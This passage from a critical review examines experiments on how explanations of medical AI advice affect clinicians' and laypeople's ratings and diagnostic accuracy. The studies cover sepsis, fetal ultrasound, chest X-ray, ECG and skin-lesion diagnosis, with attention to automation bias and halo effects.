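Two experiments on other tasks avoid some of these problems, because the tasks had correct answers and participants gave estimates before and after the advice. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, in an online study. Participants read a patient's history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the AI's prediction, and estimated again. Each did this for two similar patients, once with an explanation and once without. The explanation coloured the past conditions that had mattered to the prediction and added conditions absent from the history that would have changed it.

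The main measure was the weight of advice, which is the influence formula with plus and minus signs ignored. Its drawback is that it gives the same score for moving toward the AI's estimate as for moving the same distance away from it. If a nurse's first estimate is 60% and the AI's is 100%, she scores 0.5 whether she moves up to 80% or down to 40%.

The median weight of advice was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one (p = 0.002), so at least half the participants didn't change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. Stated trust, confidence and intention to use the system did not differ significantly between the two versions, so a developer who measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

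Participants also rated the explanation's quality on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. These ratings correlated strongly with stated trust in the explained system (0.77) and intention to use it (0.67). But all three measures are questionnaire answers from the same people, so a general liking for the system could explain the correlations. Panigutti and colleagues don't report whether the quality ratings correlated with the weight of advice, so the study can't show whether the people who rated the explanation highly were the ones who followed the advice.

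The explanation influenced participants although it left most of them unsatisfied, which suggests a gap between satisfaction and influence. One doctor complained that the screen showed too much information and slowed the decision. The researchers suggest that automation bias may have played a part. They used only patients whose heart attack the AI had predicted correctly, so any move towards its advice was an improvement. The explanation might have been just as persuasive if the AI had wrongly predicted a heart attack.

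### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, compared ratings with performance and found a strong relationship. At the University of Oxford, they asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging by eye was unfamiliar.

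Each participant assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They had no AI in the first stage, saw the AI's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images, to suggest that the fetus was a certain age because it looked like others of that age.

The average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and 14.3 when the explanation was added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and participants differed widely. Six did better with the explanation than with the estimate alone, and four did worse.

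After the third stage, participants rated their agreement with "I found the explanations helpful in making my estimates". This rating correlated with the change in error (r = −0.74, p = 0.014), so participants who said the explanations helped tended to be the ones whose error fell. This is evidence that perceived usefulness tracked actual usefulness, at least across participants.

The Oxford result may differ partly because the rating and the outcome matched. The researchers asked participants about help with their estimates and measured whether those estimates improved. The sepsis experiment compared usefulness ratings with how closely participants followed the AI. The Oxford participants also assessed many more images, so chance affected each person's average much less.

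With ten people, the 95% interval for the strength of the correlation runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.93. The researchers tested many other predictors, including age and experience, and only answers about the explanations were significant. The explanation stage always came last, so practice could have contributed to some of the changes.

Alternatively, the ratings may have reflected how willing participants were to follow the model. The model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so following it more closely would usually help. Individual results give this idea mixed support.

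| Participant | Change in average error (days) | Estimates within the AI's range, without and with explanation | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | 49%, 98% | They improved trust and understanding |
| 1 | −7.1 | 29%, 37% | They showed where to look but were sometimes completely off |
| 8 | +4.4 | 97%, 69% | They removed any interest in the AI's opinion |

Participant 0 improved by following the AI more, and participant 8 got worse by abandoning it. Participant 1 improved as much as participant 0 while still disagreeing with the AI on most images. Comments could also mislead, since participant 9 said it was interesting to see how the AI reached its estimates but had the largest increase in error, 4.6 days.

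If willingness to follow the AI's advice explains much of the correlation, the correlation could reverse with a worse model, because clinicians who found the explanations helpful would follow more bad advice and make larger errors. The article doesn't report the correlation between helpfulness and weight of advice, which would help test this explanation.

Nothing the researchers knew about participants before the third stage predicted who would benefit. Nicolson and colleagues found that average reliance, measured by weight of advice, hardly changed, from 0.65 without the explanation to 0.71 with it. A hospital could ask clinicians for a rating after a trial period, but measuring their errors directly would be better if the hospital knows the right answers.

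### Newer studies

Nobody seems to have repeated either sepsis experiment. The closest successor is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), in which 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions before and after seeing AI advice. They accepted the advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with results from SHAP, a common method for calculating feature importance. Trust, satisfaction and usability scores correlated with acceptance.

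This looks like the opposite of the sepsis result, but doctors can accept advice that doesn't help. The correlation may also come partly from pooling the three versions, since doctors may have both preferred the clinical explanation and accepted more advice when they saw it.

Explanations may improve dosing more when doctors have a clearer standard of accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a recommended insulin dose alone did little to improve clinicians' accuracy, while a dose with a reasonable explanation improved it significantly. This is evidence that the explanations were useful, but it doesn't show that ratings could have predicted their usefulness.

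A larger study, *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, concerns work schedules, not patients. It reports a correlation of 0.456 between how much 156 nurses used a scheduling system's explanations and how satisfied they were. Using the explanations may have made the nurses more satisfied, or satisfied nurses may have used them more. In a study of 19 doctors, a true correlation of that size would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance.

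## Chest X-ray experiments: what changes a clinician's rating

A doctor may give a high rating because she found the explanation helpful, agreed with the diagnosis, or thought well of whoever seemed to be giving the advice. A correlation between ratings and decisions can't separate these reasons, but researchers can do so by giving different doctors the same advice and changing one thing about how they present it. If the ratings then differ, the content of the advice can't be the cause.

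Chest X-rays suit these experiments because many kinds of doctor read them and a panel of experts can usually settle the right diagnosis.

### The same advice from an AI or a radiologist

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. Each case included an X-ray, a short history, and advice consisting of a list of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice. The researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts. Every participant received wrong advice for two of the eight cases, chosen at random.

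For each case, the doctors answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The quality rating was the average of the four answers. It rated the advice, but the list of findings was also partly an explanation because it gave visible evidence for the diagnosis. For the wrong advice, the researchers made up plausible findings that supported the wrong diagnosis.

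| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating when the label said "radiologist" instead of "AI" | +0.53 (p = 0.001) | +0.22 (p = 0.165) |
| Change in rating when the advice was wrong | −1.00 (p < 0.001) | −0.40 (p = 0.002) |
| Doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point higher when they thought it came from a colleague rather than an AI. But the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Radiologists would therefore follow the AI about as readily as a colleague, though a hospital that looked only at the ratings might expect them to resist it. In both groups, accuracy was slightly higher with the human label (p = 0.18 and 0.08), so a small effect on behaviour remains possible.

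Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists were biased against the AI. The evidence that the groups differed in this bias is weak, because a gap as large as 0.53 against 0.22 would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.16, based on the published standard errors). The evidence that they differed in how they rated wrong advice (1.00 against 0.40) is much stronger.

The last two rows of the table show that lower ratings did little to keep doctors from accepting wrong advice. Each doctor saw two wrong diagnoses, so the figures imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of them and the other physicians about 62%. Radiologists accepted half even though they rated the wrong advice a full point lower on average. The scoring was also generous, because a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a correct answer even if the diagnosis she proposed instead was wrong too.

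Blinding the raters to the source would remove this bias, which this experiment suggests is about half a point when radiologists compare an AI with a colleague. Nobody tested whether the remaining differences in ratings would predict accuracy better.

### Mistakes on earlier cases

The preference for human advice disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment without any wrong advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians, and used the same X-rays and two labels. This time the label changed the quality rating by only 0.03 points (p = 0.77). The abstract states that physicians rated the AI's advice higher, but the article's results don't support this.

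The researchers compared the ratings of correct advice in the two experiments, leaving out the cases in the second one that had an explanation.

| Label on the correct advice | First experiment (some other advice was wrong) | Second experiment (all advice was correct) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Doctors who also received some wrong advice rated correct advice from the "AI" 0.32 points lower, but receiving wrong advice made no difference to ratings of correct advice from "Dr. Johnson". Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors forgive a colleague's mistakes more easily than a machine's. Similarly, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites studies in which trust in an automated system fell quickly after an error and often never fully recovered.

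The two experiments took place two years apart with different participants, so something else may have changed in between. The first experiment could provide a better test. The researchers randomised the order of the cases and published the data, so someone could compare each doctor's ratings before and after she first received wrong advice.

If the effect is real, a doctor's score for a correct output depends partly on the errors she has already seen. A developer who demonstrates a product on ten cases that it gets right will get higher scores than a hospital would get for the same outputs in daily use. Researchers who compare two explanation methods should therefore show both groups of raters the same share of wrong outputs, preferably the share that doctors would see in practice. The evidence for this remedy is indirect and consists of the 0.32-point gap, which a study with equal shares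 would not have produced.

### Arrows, boxes and typical examples

The second experiment also tested an explanation, in the form of arrows on the X-ray pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Each doctor saw them in half of their cases. A radiologist had drawn the arrows, so they could not show how a model reached its diagnosis. The researchers had to leave out two of the eight cases: a normal X-ray with nothing to point at, and one whose arrows were missing because of a technical fault.

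| Effect of the arrows | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating (1 to 7) | +0.11 (p = 0.195) | +0.24 (p = 0.011) |
| Diagnostic accuracy | +3.4 points (p = 0.120) | +5.7 points (p = 0.042) |

Ratings and accuracy rose together here, but that doesn't establish that ratings predict usefulness, because arrows that only made doctors more likely to follow the advice would have produced the same results. All the advice was correct, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the doctor agreed with it. The table also doesn't show that the arrows helped non-radiologists more, despite the article's title, because the gap between 5.7 and 3.4 points is well within the range of chance.

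Confidence followed a different pattern from both. The arrows hardly affected it, but radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, even though they rated its quality no higher. Whether radiologists appeared to prefer the AI therefore depended on whether they were asked about confidence or quality.

To test whether an explanation encourages automation bias, researchers have to include wrong advice. In 2022, another team tested 132 radiologists and 88 internal and emergency physicians in the United States, most of them still in training. The team reused the earlier panel's eight X-rays and again gave each doctor six correct and two wrong pieces of advice, all of which appeared to come from an AI. Some doctors saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The rest saw a typical X-ray of the suggested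 disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, doctors who saw boxes got 7.5 more diagnoses right per hundred than doctors who saw typical examples. When the advice was wrong, the difference was too uncertain to interpret, plausibly anywhere from 11 percentage points in favour of the typical examples to 6 in favour of the boxes.

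After each case, the doctors rated the usefulness of the AI's advice on two questions, scored together from −4 to 4. The type of explanation made no significant difference to this score, even though it clearly affected their accuracy. The researchers infer that explanations can influence doctors without their noticing, which may be right. But the ratings did differ by 0.35 points, apparently in favour of the boxes (p = 0.07 before correction for multiple tests, 0.37 after). A larger study might have found that ratings and accuracy were both higher with the same type of explanation. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type was useful.

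The researchers also measured trust without asking doctors about it. They divided how closely a doctor's final diagnosis matched the AI's by the number of seconds the doctor spent on the advice. As a rough illustration, a doctor who fully adopts the AI's diagnosis after 10 seconds would score 10, and one who does so after 25 seconds would score 4. The researchers describe a high score as reliance without verification. Boxes raised the score by about the same amount when the advice was correct (1.37) as when it was wrong (1.32). This is consistent with automation bias, because doctors accepted the advice faster whether or not it was correct.

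A simpler reason for the higher scores is that doctors can look at a box faster than at a second X-ray with a caption. If two groups of doctors accepted the same amount of advice, but one took 19.0 seconds and the other 22.7, the faster group's trust score would be 19% higher even if it were no less careful.

The low accuracy with wrong advice is harder to dismiss. Only about a quarter of these diagnoses were right, although every doctor had examined the X-ray before the advice appeared. This suggests that looking first is not enough to prevent automation bias when doctors don't have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing advice only when a doctor asks for it, but they did not test this.

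The practical remedy is for rating studies to include wrong advice and record each doctor's decision alongside the rating. If the experiment with boxes had used only correct advice, the boxes would have looked like a clear success, and nobody would have learned how often doctors accept wrong advice.

### Persuasive text

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the first study discussed here to use explanations from a working model. The team trained the model to detect conditions such as pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, and to write a sentence of evidence in the style of a radiology report. They also produced heatmaps with Grad-CAM. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

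Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four versions of the AI: advice alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. The AI suggested one condition per image and was right 70% of the time. Participants answered that the condition was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers told them that each version was a different AI, although the same classifier made all the predictions. Any difference in how participants judged the four AIs therefore had to come from the explanations.

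At the end, participants ranked the four versions.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 39% |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 7% |

The form of the explanation also changed how accurate the clinicians thought each AI was. They guessed that the one with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

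When the advice was wrong, however, participants given text were the least accurate of the three groups with explanations, 6.2 percentage points below those given heatmaps and 7.3 points below those given both. In these cases, participants were more accurate with the version they ranked last than with the one they ranked first. They agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when it gave text explanations, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions.

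More agreement with the AI helps when the AI is right. When the advice was correct but the explanation had many errors, participants with text did 6.6 points better than those with heatmaps, because a poor heatmap made them more likely to reject the advice than poor text did. Accuracy over all 80 X-rays did not differ significantly between the four versions. A hospital that followed the ranking and chose text would therefore not necessarily see more mistakes overall, at least with an AI that was right 70% of the time. With a less accurate AI, the extra agreement would start to cause more mistakes than it prevented.

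Explanations were most dangerous when they were factually accurate but accompanied wrong advice. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, yet three expert radiologists rated its explanations highly for accuracy. This can happen because a cloudy patch on an X-ray may fit several diagnoses, so an accurate description of it can support a wrong diagnosis. In such cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when they had a text explanation than when they had none.

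Adding a heatmap to the text reduced the over-reliance. The combination did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, with a largely correct explanation of correct advice or a largely incorrect explanation of wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. This advantage held after correction for multiple tests, although some of the study's other results lost significance. Heatmaps are not a reliable safeguard in general, since in the JAMA experiment they recovered only a small part of the accuracy that clinicians lost to deliberately biased models.

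Explanations don't always increase doctors' trust. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with higher stated trust in four of seven medical imaging studies and had little or no effect in two. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians who saw how much each symptom had contributed to the AI's output reported slightly less trust (4.62 against 4.95) than those who saw the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Showing clinicians similar past cases made no significant difference. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, because a list of contributions may remind a doctor how little information about the patient the system uses.

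*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is at the other extreme. Ten specialists used a simulated AI to judge how far lung cancers had spread, and all three types of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system than no explanation did. Because every type beat no explanation, the ratings are little help to a developer choosing among them. The specialists also knew when they were getting an explanation, and could probably guess that the researchers hoped they would like it.

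### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one thing raises the score for another. The main worry with explanations is that a doctor who thinks the AI's answer is correct will rate its explanation highly without examining it closely.

After each case, Kayser and colleagues asked participants how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right. Participants gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, even after the analysis controlled for whether the advice was correct and how factually correct the experts thought the explanation was. The difference was larger for text explanations than for heatmaps. This could be a halo effect, in which agreeing with the AI makes its explanation seem more useful, but a persuasive explanation might also both earn a high rating and bring about the agreement.

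The ratings still contained some information, because they were higher when participants reached the right answer. This link was about equally strong for all types of explanation. Participants generally preferred correct explanations, but when they rightly rejected the AI's advice, they found less correct heatmaps more useful. A heatmap that highlighted an irrelevant area had helped them notice the AI's mistake, as the heatmap over the letter N could have done at the invented Northside hospital.

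An experiment with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, gives further reason to doubt that doctors judge explanations on their own merits. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 25 residents and 19 specialists in cardiology to diagnose 20 ECGs with a simulated AI, whose diagnoses were right in 70% of cases. Each diagnosis came with a written explanation. Participants believed the AI had generated these explanations, but a cardiologist had written them all and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

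Readers scored how comprehensible, appropriate (plausible, correct and related to the advice) and useful each explanation was. An explanation can be clear but wrong, so a careful rater should sometimes score it high for comprehensibility and low for appropriateness. But the three scores were strongly correlated (0.80 to 0.86). Cabitza and colleagues treat this as evidence that the questionnaire is reliable and average the scores into one measure of quality. The correlations could equally mean that readers based all three scores on a general impression of the explanation.

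On that measure, correct explanations scored only slightly higher than wrong ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). Case difficulty may account for even this difference, because the wrong explanations were concentrated in the harder cases. All five easy ECGs had correct explanations, compared with two of the six difficult ones.

In the ECG experiment, readers who rated the explanations more highly changed more of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, though the 0.39 was not quite statistically significant. In the sepsis experiment with 86 doctors, usefulness ratings were not correlated with changes in prescriptions. The ECG result suggests that ratings can predict influence, but high ratings seem to have accompanied both harmful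 and helpful influence. Some readers may also have changed their diagnosis when they saw the AI's, before they read the explanation, and then approved of an explanation that justified the change.

Cabitza and colleagues argue against one kind of halo effect, in which people who already trust AI give its explanations better scores. Readers' trust at the start correlated only weakly with their ratings (0.27, not significant), although with 44 readers the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Trust at the end correlated much more strongly, at 0.71. Cabitza and colleagues think the explanations increased readers' trust, but the same correlation could arise if readers had come to like the system for other reasons.

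Asking readers for their own diagnosis first made practically no difference to how they rated the explanations, even though it significantly affected their diagnostic accuracy. Roughly half the readers had to write down a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the others saw the AI's diagnosis along with the ECG. The ratings alone would not have revealed the effect on accuracy, which would have mattered if the patients had been real.

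A better remedy for the halo effect is to have separate experts score the explanations for factual correctness while other doctors use them to make decisions. Kayser and colleagues did this, and the experts' scores helped to predict when explanations would help or harm. For example, participants' accuracy fell by 4.9 points when a heatmap's quality didn't match the correctness of the advice. The participants' own ranking could not have predicted this, because they ranked each version once for all its cases together.

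The experts' scores may also reflect a halo effect, since the experts judged whether the AI's advice was correct as well. To rule this out, researchers could show two groups the same explanation, one with a correct diagnosis and the other with a wrong one. For example, "There is a cloudy area at the base of both lungs" could accompany either pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung. If the sentence scored 4.5 with the right diagnosis and 3.0 with the wrong one, the 1.5-point gap would measure the halo effect. None of these experiments made that comparison.

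### Specialists and other doctors

Radiologists are better than other physicians at giving low ratings to bad advice. In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher for usefulness than wrong advice, while other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. The contrast between the two groups was much the same in the first experiment, with the two labels.

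A one-point gap doesn't reliably separate correct advice from wrong advice, because ratings of equally good advice vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 points in the first experiment. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a radiologist would rate the correct advice higher in about 71 out of 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong piece of advice. The other physicians would do so in about 59, compared with 50 by chance.

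In the ECG experiment, the specialists gave lower ratings than the residents. If we picked one resident and one specialist at random, the resident would have given the higher average rating about three times in four. Residents also trusted AI more at the end of the experiment than at the start, while the specialists' trust did not change significantly. Similarly, nurse practitioners in the strep throat study reported more trust than physicians.

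In the second experiment with the two labels, radiologists rated the advice 0.24 points higher than the other physicians did, so specialists aren't always harsher. All of that advice was correct, whereas 40% of the ECG explanations were faulty. Both results would make sense if specialists are better at telling good from bad. Cabitza and colleagues could test this by comparing specialists' and residents' ratings separately for correct and faulty explanations, but their article doesn't report those ratings. They suggest instead that the residents learned more from the explanations or were more used to AI.

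Researchers can handle these differences by reporting each group's ratings separately. If a panel had equal numbers of radiologists and other physicians, the average gap between correct and wrong advice would be 0.70 points, which describes neither group. That average would also change if more emergency physicians joined the panel, even if the AI stayed the same. Specialists are better suited to finding errors in explanations, but the doctors who will use the system have to test whether it helps them. Those doctors often lack specialist training, for example in an emergency department at night.

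Job titles are still a crude guide to who judges advice well. More than a quarter of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses, and 17% of the other physicians rejected both. Gaube and colleagues tested several characteristics, including years of practice, attitude to AI and knowledge of AI, and found none that predicted who follows wrong advice in either group. These doctors had volunteered for an online survey, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

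A hospital therefore can't pick reliable raters with a background questionnaire. It could mix some cases with known errors into every rating session and see which doctors score those cases lower. A doctor who gives a 6 to a well-written explanation of the wrong diagnosis may have good reasons for her other scores, but the hospital should know about that 6 before relying on the others.

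## Skin diagnosis: expert quality scores against users' accuracy

The clinicians who rate an explanation are often not the people who will use it. For example, a company might ask three specialists to approve the explanations in an app for family doctors or patients. The specialists' scores are a good guide only if users make better diagnoses with the explanations rated highly. In Kayser and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, radiologists' scores helped to predict when an explanation would be useful, but a larger experiment with photographs of skin had less encouraging results.

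Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked three dermatologists to score a set of AI explanations and then tested the explanations on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 under a different title. The detailed figures come from the 2025 preprint, but the lead author gives the same main results for laypeople in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the journal version.

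### Four versions of the AI

Each layperson saw photographs of 12 skin lesions and decided whether each was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right about ten of them. The physicians had a harder task. They also saw 12 photographs but had to type in their top three diagnoses, and most of the pictures showed one of four conditions that doctors find difficult to recognise, such as Lyme disease. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases.

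The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions:

- **Bare prediction:** the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was
- **Heatmap:** the prediction and a Grad-CAM overlay
- **Similar images:** the prediction and three photographs with the same diagnosis
- **Written explanation:** the prediction and a few bullet points by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images

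An image classifier made each diagnosis, and the researchers then sent it with the photograph to GPT-4V, now an old model, and asked for the reasons behind it. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation therefore supported the wrong diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so its explanation could match the real basis for the classifier's diagnosis only by coincidence.

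The dermatologists scored every explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness (how accurate it was, given the image) and informativeness (how well it could support a diagnosis). Neither score measures faithfulness, because both concern the explanation and the skin rather than the model. Xu and colleagues averaged the three dermatologists' scores and classed an explanation as high quality if both averages were at least 3.

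The three dermatologists agreed modestly, with kappas of 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. Because the researchers reduced the scores to two categories, one dermatologist's score could change an explanation's category. An explanation that got a 3 from all three counted as high quality, but it would have counted as low quality if one of them had given it a 2. Some explanations probably ended up in the wrong category, which would make the scores look like a worse guide to users' accuracy than they are.

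### What the scores predicted for laypeople

With the AI's help, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all the improvement was on ordinary moles, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each version.

| Version | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
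| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The versions that helped users most when the AI was right also hurt them most when it was wrong, as we would expect if they simply made people follow the AI more. Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither effect was significant alone, but the 11.3-point difference between them was (p = 0.032).

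Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, all four versions would lower laypeople's accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

If the dermatologists' scores predicted usefulness, laypeople should have done better with the explanations that scored well. The next table compares low-quality with high-quality explanations, using figures I calculated from the coefficients in the supplement. A positive figure means that accuracy rose more, or fell less, with the low-quality ones.

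| Low quality compared with high quality (points) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | −2.3 | −8.5 |
| Similar images | +3.9 | −7.2 |
| Written explanation | +9.6 | −1.1 |

When the AI was right, laypeople's accuracy improved more with the written explanations that dermatologists had rated poorly. When it was wrong, the quality of the written explanation made almost no difference. The scores may have been more informative for heatmaps and similar-image explanations, since low-rated ones were associated with larger losses in accuracy when the AI was wrong. But these estimates are imprecise. The supplement gives an interval for only one of the six, the +3.9 for similar-image explanations, which ranges from −4.9 to 12.7.

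Xu and colleagues instead compared the kinds of explanation with one another. When the AI was right and the explanation was low quality, laypeople's accuracy rose 11.3 points more with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 9.3 points more than with similar images. High-quality explanations showed no significant difference. They conclude that laypeople trust written explanations even when the quality is poor, though they inferred this trust from accuracy and did not measure it. The p-values for the two low-quality differences are 0.002 and 0.011 in the article but 0.020 and 0.041 in the supplement. The supplement's values would not be significant after a strict correction for the eight comparisons in its table.

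*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article about the study, reports that non-experts were more convinced by vague or generic explanations. That may be true, but the researchers did not randomise explanation quality, so the low-quality explanations accompanied different photographs from the high-quality ones. GPT-4V might write a vague explanation because a lesion has few obvious features, and laypeople might gain more from the AI on those lesions. A better test would show two groups the same lesion and diagnosis, but give one group a specific explanation and the other a vague one.

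Explanations that experts scored highly could still mislead users when the AI was wrong. Among these high-quality explanations, the written ones lowered laypeople's accuracy by 12 points more than the heatmaps did (p = 0.033). In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist could reasonably call a statement like this correct, because benign moles can be lopsided too. Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations rarely invented features but often relied on ambiguous ones. Kayser and colleagues saw the same problem in chest X-rays, where accurate descriptions made wrong diagnoses more convincing.

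The experiment's design may also have made the written explanations more persuasive. The laypeople first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), and the researchers told GPT-4V to follow the same rule. Its explanations therefore used criteria the participants had just learned, whereas with a heatmap they had to work out how the coloured area related to the rule.

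### What the scores predicted for physicians

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. All four versions improved their accuracy considerably.

| Version | Gain in first diagnosis (points) | Gain in any of three diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heatmap | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
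| Written explanation | 17.7 | 36.9 |

Written explanations came last in both columns, although a radiology experiment had the opposite result for written rationales. The 8.1-point gap between written explanations and the bare prediction in the first column was not significant, with an interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but this is true only of their first diagnosis. They did slightly better with heatmaps when all three diagnoses were counted. A safer conclusion is that none of the explanations clearly improved on the bare prediction.

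One table in the supplement seems to contradict this, apparently because its last seven rows are out of order. It shows a significant advantage for written explanations when all three diagnoses count (p = 0.037), but that p-value belongs to a test of critical thinking.

According to Xu and colleagues, high-quality written explanations were no more helpful to physicians than lower-quality ones. The analysis by quality can compare written explanations only with heatmaps and similar images, because the bare prediction had no explanation to score. When the AI was right, physicians with written explanations gained 5.0 points less than those with similar images if both were high quality, and 11.7 points less if both were low quality, but neither difference was significant.

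The supplement provides little evidence about whether physicians did better with high-quality explanations than with low-quality ones. For similar images, the difference was 0.8 points, with an interval extending about 15 points in each direction. For written explanations, one table implies that physicians gained about 6 points more from the low-quality ones, and the next implies about 6 points less.

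The experts' quality scores might have predicted users' accuracy with heatmaps. When the explanations were high quality and the advice was correct, physicians gained 60 points more from heatmaps than from written explanations. Heatmaps were only about 4 points ahead overall, so this gap is hard to believe unless very few of them were high quality. The tables are inconsistent here too.

The physicians also rated the explanations on four statements based on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, such as whether the explanations helped them make the final decision. Those who gave higher ratings did not improve significantly more (p = 0.20). This resembles the sepsis result and has a similar weakness, since each physician gave one set of ratings for all 12 cases. The analysis also included physicians who had seen only the prediction and its confidence level. For each extra point on the scale,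 the gain in accuracy could plausibly have been between −0.3 and 1.6 percentage points. If the scale adds up the four answers, two physicians could easily be ten points apart, so ratings might still have predicted a sizeable difference in accuracy gains.

### Resistance to wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points with any version. Xu and colleagues call this resilience. The lead author told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas laypeople use the same explanations to form an opinion.

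This may well happen, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so they had few correct answers to lose. If their accuracy was similar on the cases the AI got wrong, following the AI every time would have lowered it by at most about 12 points, whereas laypeople's accuracy could have fallen by about 70.

The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. A physician who always copied the AI's answer would have been right about 79% of the time. With the AI's help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60%. Many seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third, which is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar tool. But physicians who give little weight to any advice will look resilient when the advice is wrong.

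There is no clear sign in the data that physicians benefited more from explanations that dermatologists thought were good. We would expect this benefit if physicians caught bad explanations by checking them. The physicians may instead have judged the AI's diagnosis directly and paid little attention to the explanation.

### Confidence and accuracy

Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written explanations than with the other versions. For laypeople, written explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong.

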